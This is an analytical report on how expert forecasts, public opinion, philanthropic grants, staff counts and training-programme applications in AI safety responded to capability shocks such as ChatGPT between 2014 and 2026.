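The wording of the question had a large effect on the forecast date. Half the respondents named the year in which the probability would reach a given level, and their answers implied 17 years to a 50% chance. The others gave a probability for a given year, and their answers implied 34 years. Both surveys used both wordings, so wording can't easily explain the change between them. Even 34 years was less than the 37 in the combined 2022 forecast. But the effect of wording does make the 13-year change an imprecise measurement.

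Small changes of opinion can also move the date a lot. In the 2022 forecast, the probability rose from 10% to 50% over 31 years, or about 1.3 percentage points a year, so a respondent who becomes a few points more confident at every date brings the 50% mark forward by several years. Forecasts for concrete tasks, such as writing a hit song, moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner than they had before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

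Their opinions about danger hardly changed, and on one question they became less gloomy.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
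| Chance that loss of control over AI causes it, median | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |

Only 149 people answered the general question about extinction in 2022, so a rise of three or four points in the mean could have gone undetected. But the answers show no sign of the large increase one might expect if researchers thought AI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner. A researcher can expect powerful AI to arrive earlier and also believe that companies are getting better at controlling it.

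In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, only slightly more than in 2022. This result favours the shock theory more than the small increase suggests, because respondents judged priority relative to the current level. If safety research grew between the surveys, about the same share of respondents still wanted more. Even so, most of this support existed before ChatGPT, so the models and letters of 2023 did not create it.

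Forecasters have kept revising their views since then. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In the first round, their most common answer, chosen by 38%, was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By the eighth round, it was the technology of the century, at 43%. The question was the same each time, but there were too many releases between the first and eighth rounds to attribute the change to any one of them.

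### Searches, page views and parliaments

The public was very curious about ChatGPT. Its article was the most read on English Wikipedia in 2023 (Fortune, 2023), with 49.4 million views according to Breen. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found that Americans searched for it more than for Taylor Swift or Drake in the period after its launch. Many of these people presumably wanted to find out what the chatbot was or use it for something like help with an essay, and that kind of attention to AI has no obvious connection with safety.

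Google Trends reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to the peak in the chosen period, and not as a number of searches. Ryazanov and colleagues describe interest in AI after the launch as several orders of magnitude above the previous year, but a scale of whole numbers up to 100 can't show a rise of more than about a hundredfold. According to the OECD's page on *Google Trends Data*, Google also groups different spellings and languages into "topics". This works well for artificial intelligence, but counting searches for the exact phrase "AI safety" misses people who use another language or ask whether AI is dangerous.

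Google searches for "AI safety" and "AI risk" were growing steadily by 2025. On 5 June of that year they jumped, stayed high for eight weeks, and then dropped back to the earlier trend on 2 August. The European Commission's consultation on rules for high-risk AI could not have started the jump, because it opened a day later, on 6 June. Such an abrupt rise and fall looks more like automated searches or a change in Google's data than a surge of public concern.

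Parliamentary records have a similar weakness. The best-known international count, in Stanford University's annual AI Index, covers all mentions of artificial intelligence, so a speech asking for data centre subsidies counts as much as one about extinction. There seems to be no comparable published series for "AI safety" alone, and one would be difficult to build because the phrase also appears in official names. British ministers, for example, used it often once the government had an AI Safety Institute.

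It is also unclear how long the rise in news coverage lasted. Earlier studies reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues found that reporting on AI began to increase sharply around 2014 to 2016, so at least some of the growth may have started before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. One of those studies, by Nguyen and Hekman, found that coverage in established English-language media declined after 2018, which would fit the fading interest in Downs's cycle. Six months of articles cannot show whether coverage after ChatGPT followed the same course, and later releases kept giving journalists new reasons to write.

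### What the public thought

Opinion polls provide the most recent evidence, extending into 2026. The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has one of the few measurements from before ChatGPT. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,232 American adults surveyed in November and December 2021 and 1,169 different people asked the same questions in April and May 2023. The second group felt more threatened by AI and was more opposed to building AI systems with minds. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

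Other events besides ChatGPT's release could have changed opinion in the seventeen months between the two waves. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and the story was covered worldwide. Because the survey was largely about whether machines can have feelings, his claim may have affected the answers as much as any new capability did. The second wave also took place just after the pause letter. AIMS is therefore good evidence that opinion changed between 2021 and 2023, but much weaker evidence of what caused the change.

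By 2026, most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from February, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

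| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 64% | 8% |

The safest reading of these polls is that worry about the pace of AI was already widespread before Mythos Preview and was still widespread five months after it. The results could also be read as a pulse, with a rise after Mythos Preview followed by a fall, but three pollsters asking different questions can easily differ by seven or eight points without any change in opinion. For instance, Pew recorded 16% of its February respondents as not sure. Among the rest, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about two-thirds in the AP-NORC poll.

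Polls that repeat the same wording give mixed results. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 47% of Americans said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, and 45% said so in March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more people used AI over the same year, while opinions of it worsened. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2024 global survey in which people had become noticeably more optimistic about AI's benefits.

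Concern has lasted better than one would expect from Downs's account, perhaps because people now encounter AI in their daily lives and don't need news coverage to remind them of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of adults use chatbots every day.

However, much of this concern may be about jobs rather than safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect American workers. Seven in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A government could respond to much of this worry with unemployment benefits and retraining, without funding any safety researchers.

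## Grant records from 2014 to 2026

Grants are a stricter test than polls of whether sudden advances in AI changed what people did. A foundation that funds AI safety research has to give up other uses of the money, while anyone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving up anything.

The largest funder for most of this period was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its published grants for technical AI safety fell in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Its commitments doubled in 2025, and it expects them to nearly triple in 2026. If ChatGPT caused this growth, the effect took about two years to appear.

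### Figures that cannot be joined

No single series covers the whole period, so the table below combines several counts. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, gives the figures for the FTX Future Fund and for 2017, 2019 and 2023. The 2021 figure comes from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from 323 dated events. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives the $62.1 million for 2022. The last three rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September statement by the head of its grantmaking in those two areas.

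| Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Estimated spending by the whole field | |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Estimated AI safety spending by the effective altruism movement, based on Open Philanthropy's grants | Grants replace the field's own spending |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants | One funder only |
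| 2022 | $62.1 million | Open Philanthropy's grants, without policy or evaluations | Narrower subject |
| 2022 | About $32 million | FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants, February to August | Different funder, and some grants may never have reached the recipients |
| 2023 | About $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | Back to Open Philanthropy, in a separate count with its own scope |
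| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | The funder's own total, with a wider scope |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same | None |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same | A forecast made in September |

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and fieldbuilding means training people and starting organisations.

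Only the last three rows share a definition, so Open Philanthropy's figures of $46 million for 2023 and $168 million for 2024 are not directly comparable. Its published technical grants seem to have fallen over the same period, from at least $43 million to about $28 million.

The early figures have the same problem. An estimate of the field's budgets from 2014 to 2017 gives the $9 million for 2017, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants alone at $43.2 million that year, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. Both figures can be right, since the first is what safety organisations spent and the second is what a funder promised.

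Large cryptocurrency gifts make 2021 hard to interpret. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and the Future of Life Institute received $25 million. The *Overview* leaves out a separate $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, which would make 2021 the biggest year for AI safety funding until 2026. But the institute has spent the money slowly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists only about $39 million of grants from it in all years. Cryptocurrency prices also explain much of the timing, because they made the donors rich that year.

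The cryptocurrency boom also produced the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by the exchange FTX and its founder's fortune. The fund opened in February 2022 and closed in November, when FTX went bankrupt. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its AI safety grants up to August at about $32 million, while *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces $18.7 million to named recipients. The *Genealogy* contrasts its total with a pledge of about $160 million, but the pledge figure probably covers all the fund's causes, so most of the gap may be unrelated to AI. Many recipients of donations made after 11 August had to return them.

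FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any annual comparison of 2022 with 2023 therefore reflects both the loss of a major funder and the best-known capability shock so far.

### Why Manifund gives $409 million for 2025

Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025, but Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the total at $409 million. Manifund, a nonprofit platform for funding AI safety projects, added up the grants on two of Coefficient's public lists. One has 189 grants for navigating transformative AI, worth $324.3 million. The other has 43 grants, worth $85.0 million, from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk.

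The total may exceed actual funding for AI safety, since catastrophic risk also includes pandemics. It is also incomplete, because Coefficient publishes some grants late and may never publish others. Totals can change even after a year has ended. The $85.0 million total was $97.0 million in mid-September 2026 and fell within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

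The gap is much larger for 2026. By mid-October the two lists included 88 grants for the year, worth $286.9 million. Coefficient had committed more than that in August alone ($352 million). The lists did not include Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads.

Grants missing from the data have already misled people about the trend. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) compiled grants from the main effective altruist funders and first concluded that total funding had fallen steadily since 2022. Readers pointed to other funders, and to signs that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco added the data and withdrew the conclusion.

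Manifund has since built a larger database called Trace. According to *Announcing Trace*, it tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026, and by 1 November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of the increase must come from adding older grants, since donors aren't known to have given $700 million in those two months. For funders that don't publish their donations, Manifund (2026) enters its best guess, and AI assigns most of the cause labels. Trace is useful for finding who funded an organisation, but its total mixes recorded grants with guesses and can't show how funding responded to a particular event.

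### The fall after 2022

The *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* took Open Philanthropy's public list of AI grants, removed the ones for policy, and sorted the rest by subject, usually from the name of the grant. This took a few hours, and the post acknowledges that some grants are in the wrong category. Without evaluations, which test what AI models can do, the totals were:

| Year | Grants excluding policy and evaluations | Change on 2022 |
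|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | −30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million | −83% |

Because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, many AI researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. The main funder of technical safety research then made fewer grants for that research, which is some evidence against the theory that capability shocks make the field grow.

The 83% figure leaves out evaluations, though, which makes the fall look worse. Evaluations received 68% of the $28 million in technical grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2024 by the time of the analysis, mostly through one call for proposals on tests for language models. A funder worried by GPT-4 might well want better tests of the next model's abilities, so the figure excludes the kind of research most likely to gain funding after GPT-4. Even with evaluations included, $28 million for most of 2024 is less than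 half of the 2022 amount.

Policy grants rose while technical grants fell. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records $10.3 million for AI governance in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023. That $8.1 million rise would offset less than half of the $18.7 million drop in technical grants between the same two years, though the comparison is rough because the two counts use different categories.

It is also unclear when the fall began, because the *Brief analysis* finds a peak in 2022 and the *Genealogy* finds one in 2021. If 2021 is right, technical grants were already falling before ChatGPT was released. Even if the peak came in 2022, funders made almost all of that year's grant decisions before the release.

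AI companies and governments did provide some new money in 2023. In October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of over $10 million through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In December, OpenAI announced another $10 million for outside researchers. Both announcements look much more like responses to that year's events. The Forum paid out most of its fund in 2024 and 2025. By November 2026, it had announced no new grants that year and seemed to be closing the fund.

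### Multi-year grants, too few staff, or poorer donors?

Open Philanthropy often lists the full amount of a multi-year grant in the first year, as it did in 2021 with an $11 million, five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

This could make a large difference. If every grant in the *Brief analysis* had run for three years with equal payments, recipients would have received about $38.8 million in 2024 from grants made since 2022, even though new grants that year totaled $10.8 million. Researchers might then have noticed little change in their budgets.

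But many grants did not cover several years. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy gave new money to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, in three consecutive years. The amount rose from $9.4 million in 2021 to $10.7 million the next year, then fell by about half, to $5.3 million, in 2023. Redwood may have needed less in 2023 because FTX had also given it $6.6 million in July 2022. Multi-year grants also can't explain why Open Philanthropy didn't add to its existing grants if ChatGPT had made the work seem much more urgent.

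The second possible explanation is a shortage of people to choose grants. A critic thought Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, replied that a shortage of grantmakers had indeed limited technical funding over the previous year or two, and that hiring them had been difficult. He added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

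A staff shortage explains a lack of growth better than it explains a fall, unless the number of grantmakers also fell. But the explanation does fit what happened next. Favaloro wrote that he had hired junior grantmakers and expected to open a call for applications within months. Open Philanthropy published a call for technical safety research in 2025, and its commitments doubled that year.

The third explanation is that donors had less money. Alexander Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the assets available to Open Philanthropy lost almost half their value during 2022. This loss and the collapse of FTX led Open Philanthropy to pause most new "longtermist" commitments in November. Open Philanthropy used the term to cover AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism.

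*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains how Open Philanthropy set a new, stricter standard for these grants. Staff ranked nearly all their grants from the previous 18 months. About 40% of the money would clearly have passed the new standard, and another 30% would have passed under some conditions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, gave three reasons for being stricter: FTX's collapse, the fall in Meta's share price, and the growing number of projects seeking money. He didn't list a new AI model as a reason, although he was writing two months after ChatGPT's release.

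The loss of wealth was real, but it is a poor explanation for most of the fall:

- Open Philanthropy's total grants rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, the year of the losses.
- Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in spite of the stricter standard, because there were more good projects without other funding.
- In Jacco's data, grants to longtermist causes were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, and those to animal welfare were 23% lower. Neither fall comes close to 83%.
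- Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, but the projection for technical grants in 2024 was still the lowest of the three years.

*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), Open Philanthropy's next annual review, even describes the financial turmoil as a reason to expand its work on catastrophic risks.

The shortage of grantmakers is the best supported of the three explanations, and multi-year grants probably explain some of the rest of the fall. The fall may also have been smaller than the public list suggests. Coefficient now says it committed $168 million in 2024, six times the $28 million of technical grants in its database for that year. Part of the difference is funding for security and fieldbuilding, and a lot of it may be grants missing from the database. Coefficient's statement doesn't cover the years before 2024, so it doesn't show whether the total on this wider definition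 rose or fell after ChatGPT.

### Why Coefficient says it is spending more

The September 2026 statement is the best direct evidence of why the largest funder expanded. It gives two reasons why the AI work is urgent.

One reason is that transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected, perhaps within a few years. The author says they now expect it sooner themselves, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, unprecedented revenue growth at frontier labs, and their own daily use of AI. The other is that a wave of new donors may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient wants to build them up before that money arrives.

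This supports the idea that better AI leads to more safety funding, but gives little support to the idea that single shocks do, since the statement names no model release as a turning point. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) is more explicit, predicting that 2025, like 2024, will bring the most capable AI system in history so far, and that this will need no spectacular breakthroughs, only "the same steady progress". These grantmakers seem to have been watching a trend, as people who follow AI research closely would.

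The latest shock also seems to explain little of the growth, because Coefficient had already doubled its commitments in 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. Mythos Preview may have contributed to the $352 million committed in August, since four months is a plausible delay for a funder. But staff had also spent the spring speeding up the grant process. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved one $10 million grant, for an institute that would bring mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first talking with its founder.

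The author had taken over AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking 18 months earlier, in about March 2025, so much of the growth could reflect new management. The statement is also meant to persuade people to found organisations and apply for money, which gives its author a reason to stress how urgent the situation is.

Coefficient's other causes provide a rough comparison group. Its biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in the first part of 2026. They had therefore grown more than fivefold before the end of 2026, while AI safety funding was expected to grow sixfold over the full three years. Coefficient is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare. If almost all of its causes are growing, a general decision to spend faster must explain some of the rise in AI safety funding. The comparison is imperfect because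 fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is also a reason to fund biosecurity.

Multi-year grants now exaggerate growth, just as they may have exaggerated the earlier fall. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The two grants add $138 million to commitments, but only about $58 million a year if the payments are equal. Even so, growth is substantial. Epoch's $68 million is more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years, so its average annual support will rise at least 2.7-fold.

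Staff time remains the main limit, according to the statement. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world choose AI safety grants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money may take years to reach anyone for this reason. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Coefficient is its main funder.)

### The other funders

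Coefficient provides most of the money. The amounts in Manifund's table add up to about $566 million for 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient, and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and the 2026 total consists largely of planned grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a more consistent record. Its gifts, most of them for reducing extinction risk from AI, came to $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. The increase in 2026 came from a second donor. Tallinn is paying for $34.1 million of that year's main round, about the same as the fund's total for 2025, and Moskovitz is paying for $29.0 million. Through this fund at least, one of the field's most committed donors has given at about the same rate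 for the four years since ChatGPT came out, a period that included the releases of GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 and Mythos Preview.

Three other philanthropic groups expect steep growth. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, and at one point aimed to direct $200 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give as much as $100 million, up from $30 million in 2025, though part of this is for other causes. The Astralis Foundation had raised more than $60 million for 2026 by August and hoped to reach $100 million.

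The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become the second-largest funder. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models but also biological security, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by 1 November.

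Small grants followed a different pattern. The Long-Term Future Fund, which often funded individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has taken over some of this role, giving more than $9 million in small grants in 2026. Small grants can have large effects. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant. Manifund chose this example for *Regranting in 2026* (2026) while raising money for more such grants, and the example does not show how often they fail.

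### Could a fall in AI company valuations end the boom?

Much of the money that funders expect will come from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. In his 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, Manifund founder Austin Chen said the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and hundreds of millions on safety. He expected billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety soon. He argued that safety funding would grow even if its ratio to AI spending stayed the same, because AI spending was growing. At a constant ratio, safety funding would also fall by half if AI spending did.

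A funder's new grants could fall faster than its wealth. Karnofsky calculated that a foundation earning 5% a year after inflation can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year and run out in roughly 20 years. A foundation with $10 billion could therefore spend about $800 million a year. Suppose it has already promised $300 million of next year's budget, leaving $500 million for new grants. If its shares then lose half their value, its annual budget drops to $400 million, which leaves $100 million for new grants, an 80% cut.

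Organisations without a grant would suffer first, while those with multi-year commitments would have time to adjust. Open Philanthropy planned roughly this for its pause in November 2022, when it said it would honour existing commitments and avoid seriously disrupting its main grantees. FTX's grantees had no such protection because their funder went bankrupt.

Coefficient is less exposed to AI startups than the OpenAI Foundation is, because its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose wealth depends heavily on Meta. But Meta is spending heavily on AI, and its shares could also fall in an AI crash. Coefficient also invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it now donates those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants independent of financial interests. This reduces a conflict of interest but does not protect AI safety funding from a crash,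 and it leaves the malaria charity with some of the risk.

A crash could also change what donors believe. In its statement, Coefficient treats the labs' revenue as evidence that powerful AI is near. If revenue fell short and valuations collapsed, donors would have less money and less reason to think the problem was urgent. A crash caused by higher interest rates or competition between labs would reduce donors' wealth but give them little evidence about the danger.

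Donor wealth and capability progress therefore also partly overlap as explanations for the boom. When better models bring in customers and raise the value of a lab's shares, an early employee can become a major safety donor without changing their views on AI. In that case, capability progress caused the donation, but through years of commercial success rather than a single alarming demonstration.

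Coefficient admits it doesn't know how much of the expected money will arrive, or when, but it is already helping organisations expand in preparation. Redwood's new grant lasts two years and Epoch's lasts three, so both will probably need to replace large amounts of funding in 2028 or 2029. Epoch plans to be about three times its former size by then.

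## Counts of organisations, researchers and papers

Grants make a field larger only if organisations can find people to hire, so counts of staff, trainees and papers are a useful check on the funding records. In these counts, the evidence that ChatGPT made the field grow is mixed. People founded technical safety organisations about as often in 2021 and 2022 as in 2023 and 2024. Applications to the best-known training programme and safety papers at the major conferences grew much faster, and both jumped in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out.

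### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the main attempt to count the whole field. Stephen McAleese used web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations. He then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had working on AI safety. Technical staff do research such as interpretability, and non-technical staff work on policy, governance and advocacy. The 2022 figures come from his earlier estimate.

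| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Non-technical work accounts for 400 of the 700 extra people, but its estimated growth rate of 71% a year is probably much too high. McAleese's table of non-technical organisations includes 25 that started in 2022 or earlier, and these had 294 staff in 2025. Unless their staff nearly tripled in three years, the 2022 estimate of 100 missed many people. If they had stayed the same size, the total would have grown from 294 to the table's 489, or 18% a year. The real rate is probably between 18% and 71%. Of the 195 people at newer organisations, 85 work for three government bodies in Britain, the EU and the United States.

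McAleese also fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and got 21% annual growth in technical staff. These curves can't show whether organisations hired faster after ChatGPT, because his table gives only each organisation's staff size in 2025. The totals for earlier years seem to add up those 2025 figures for every organisation that existed at the time, which would give Anthropic 40 safety staff in 2021, the year it started. The curve would then mostly reflect when organisations began and would leave out hiring at existing ones.

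McAleese's old forecast is more useful, because he published it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. It implied 484 technical staff in 2025, and the new count is 604, which is 25% more. The extra 120 people can't all be credited to ChatGPT and the releases that followed, because the new list is also more complete than the old one. Organisations that were active in 2022, including three that have since closed, have 386 staff in the new table, compared with the 300 he estimated at the time. Some of that difference is hiring since 2022, and the rest is people his first search missed.

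Readers said some counts were too low and others too high. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that a list of self-described safety organisations misses many academics and many Chinese groups. The same reader put the center's technical staff at 18, while the table lists 10. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff were working on risks from very advanced AI.

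The figures for frontier labs also look low. The table lists a total of 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the non-technical list omits Anthropic's policy staff.

### When the organisations started

Founding dates are easier to check than staff numbers. McAleese's corrected list has 69 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, and a few, such as OpenAI, are on both lists. The correction removed a duplicate entry for Apart Research from the technical list.

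| Year founded | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 13 | 17 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 2 |

In the technical field, 23 organisations started in 2021 and 2022, and 25 in 2023 and 2024. The two groups were also similar in size, with 227 and 219 active staff respectively in 2025. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so it can't have prompted more than one or two of the foundings in the first group. The field was therefore already producing new organisations at its later rate before the general public had used a chatbot of this kind. GPT-3 is one possible cause of the increase in 2021.

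Non-technical organisations follow a different pattern. Six were founded in 2021–2022 and 18 in 2023–2024. They include government bodies and campaign groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI. This is roughly what one would expect if ChatGPT mainly changed the minds of politicians and the public, while technical researchers had been following language models for years.

ChatGPT may have affected technical work even though the founding rate stayed flat. FTX had just collapsed and Open Philanthropy had tightened its standards, so the number of new organisations might have fallen further in 2023 without the excitement about AI. Founders also need time to raise money, which could explain why the number of new organisations was highest in 2024.

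The dates also have problems. So few of the 69 technical organisations are listed as closed (three) that McAleese probably missed others that had disappeared by the time he searched. Adding them would raise the figures for the earlier years most. The founding year for a professor's research group may be when the professor set up the laboratory, not when it began working on safety. METR is dated to 2023, but its team began work in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center, which is also on the list. Most of these corrections would make the period before ChatGPT look busier.

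### Applicants and places

The best yearly evidence on newcomers comes from MATS, a nonprofit that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) describe its summer 2023 programme, and Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe the next one. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers applications from summer 2024 onwards.

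| Programme | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 8 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 7 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 11 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 93 | 14 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 18 |

(The 93 is the number of fellows whom mentors later evaluated, from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, so the number of places may have been slightly higher. The 120 comes from MATS's *Summer 2026*.)

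Between the summers of 2023 and 2026, applications rose almost fivefold while places doubled. Summer programmes attract more people than winter ones, so it is best to compare summers only with other summers. Applications rose 157% from summer 2023 to summer 2024, 23% the next year and 52% the year after that. Submitting an application also became easier. In 2023, most applicants had to answer difficult questions from individual mentors, while in 2026 they began with a general form.

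If ChatGPT caused the big jump in applications, the effect took well over a year to appear. Both 2023 programmes recruited after GPT-4's release, and each drew fewer than 500 applications. Such a delay is plausible because many newcomers would have had to retrain before applying.

Applications for summer 2026 closed on 18 January, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the model did not contribute to that summer's record. Advertising may have contributed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said the programme had only just started advertising.

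BlueDot Impact, whose introductory courses people often take before a programme like MATS, has grown even faster. Its 2022 alignment course received 450 applications and offered 342 places. Kidd estimated in the interview that applications to BlueDot were growing by about 370% a year. He credited BlueDot's marketing for the growth and said that this rate could not continue.

### More applicants, or more people who can do the work?

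Applications measure interest, and many of the people who apply could not yet do safety research. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 unique applicants for summer 2026. A basic screen rejected only about a tenth of them, and mentors or their teams reviewed 804. Mentors ranked 189 as people they might take, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

More than 189 people may have been good enough, since mentors have limited time, and someone with room for two trainees has little reason to rank 20. Rocket and colleagues wrote that the best of the people they turned down for the winter of 2023–24 were generally quite talented. Nearly all the mentors in that programme said another trainee would have taken time away from their own projects.

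MATS also lacked funding for more trainees in both its summer and winter 2023 programmes. For the winter programme, MATS and the charity that paid the stipends cut them from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more people. Without the cut, the programme would have had about 45 places, fewer than the summer one. This fits the grant records, in which funding for technical safety fell after 2022.

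According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of those who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. That still leaves more than 1,600 first-time applicants, over three times the total number of applicants for summer 2023.

Applicants may have become better qualified as well as more numerous. The share with a doctorate rose from 20% (about 240 people) in summer 2024 to 28% (about 360) in winter 2025–26. It then appears to have dropped to 8% in summer 2026, but a quarter of that year's applicants have no education level on record, so the drop may come from a change in the form. A doctorate is also only a rough sign of research ability, and these doctorates may be in unrelated subjects.

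Kidd said that the field was growing by about 25% a year, much more slowly than applications to MATS. (He took the 25% from McAleese, so it doesn't confirm McAleese's figures.) He thought the field was growing more slowly mainly because organisations had very high hiring standards. Hiring managers told MATS that they had money and open positions but could not find enough suitable people. A fast-growing organisation needs recruits who can soon manage others, since each new researcher takes up some of a manager's time. He said that even people who had retrained often could not get a job.

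A sudden advance in AI capability can double the number of people who want to work on AI safety without much changing the number who do, at least for several years. Mentors and research managers are the scarcest and take the longest to train.

### What trainees did afterwards

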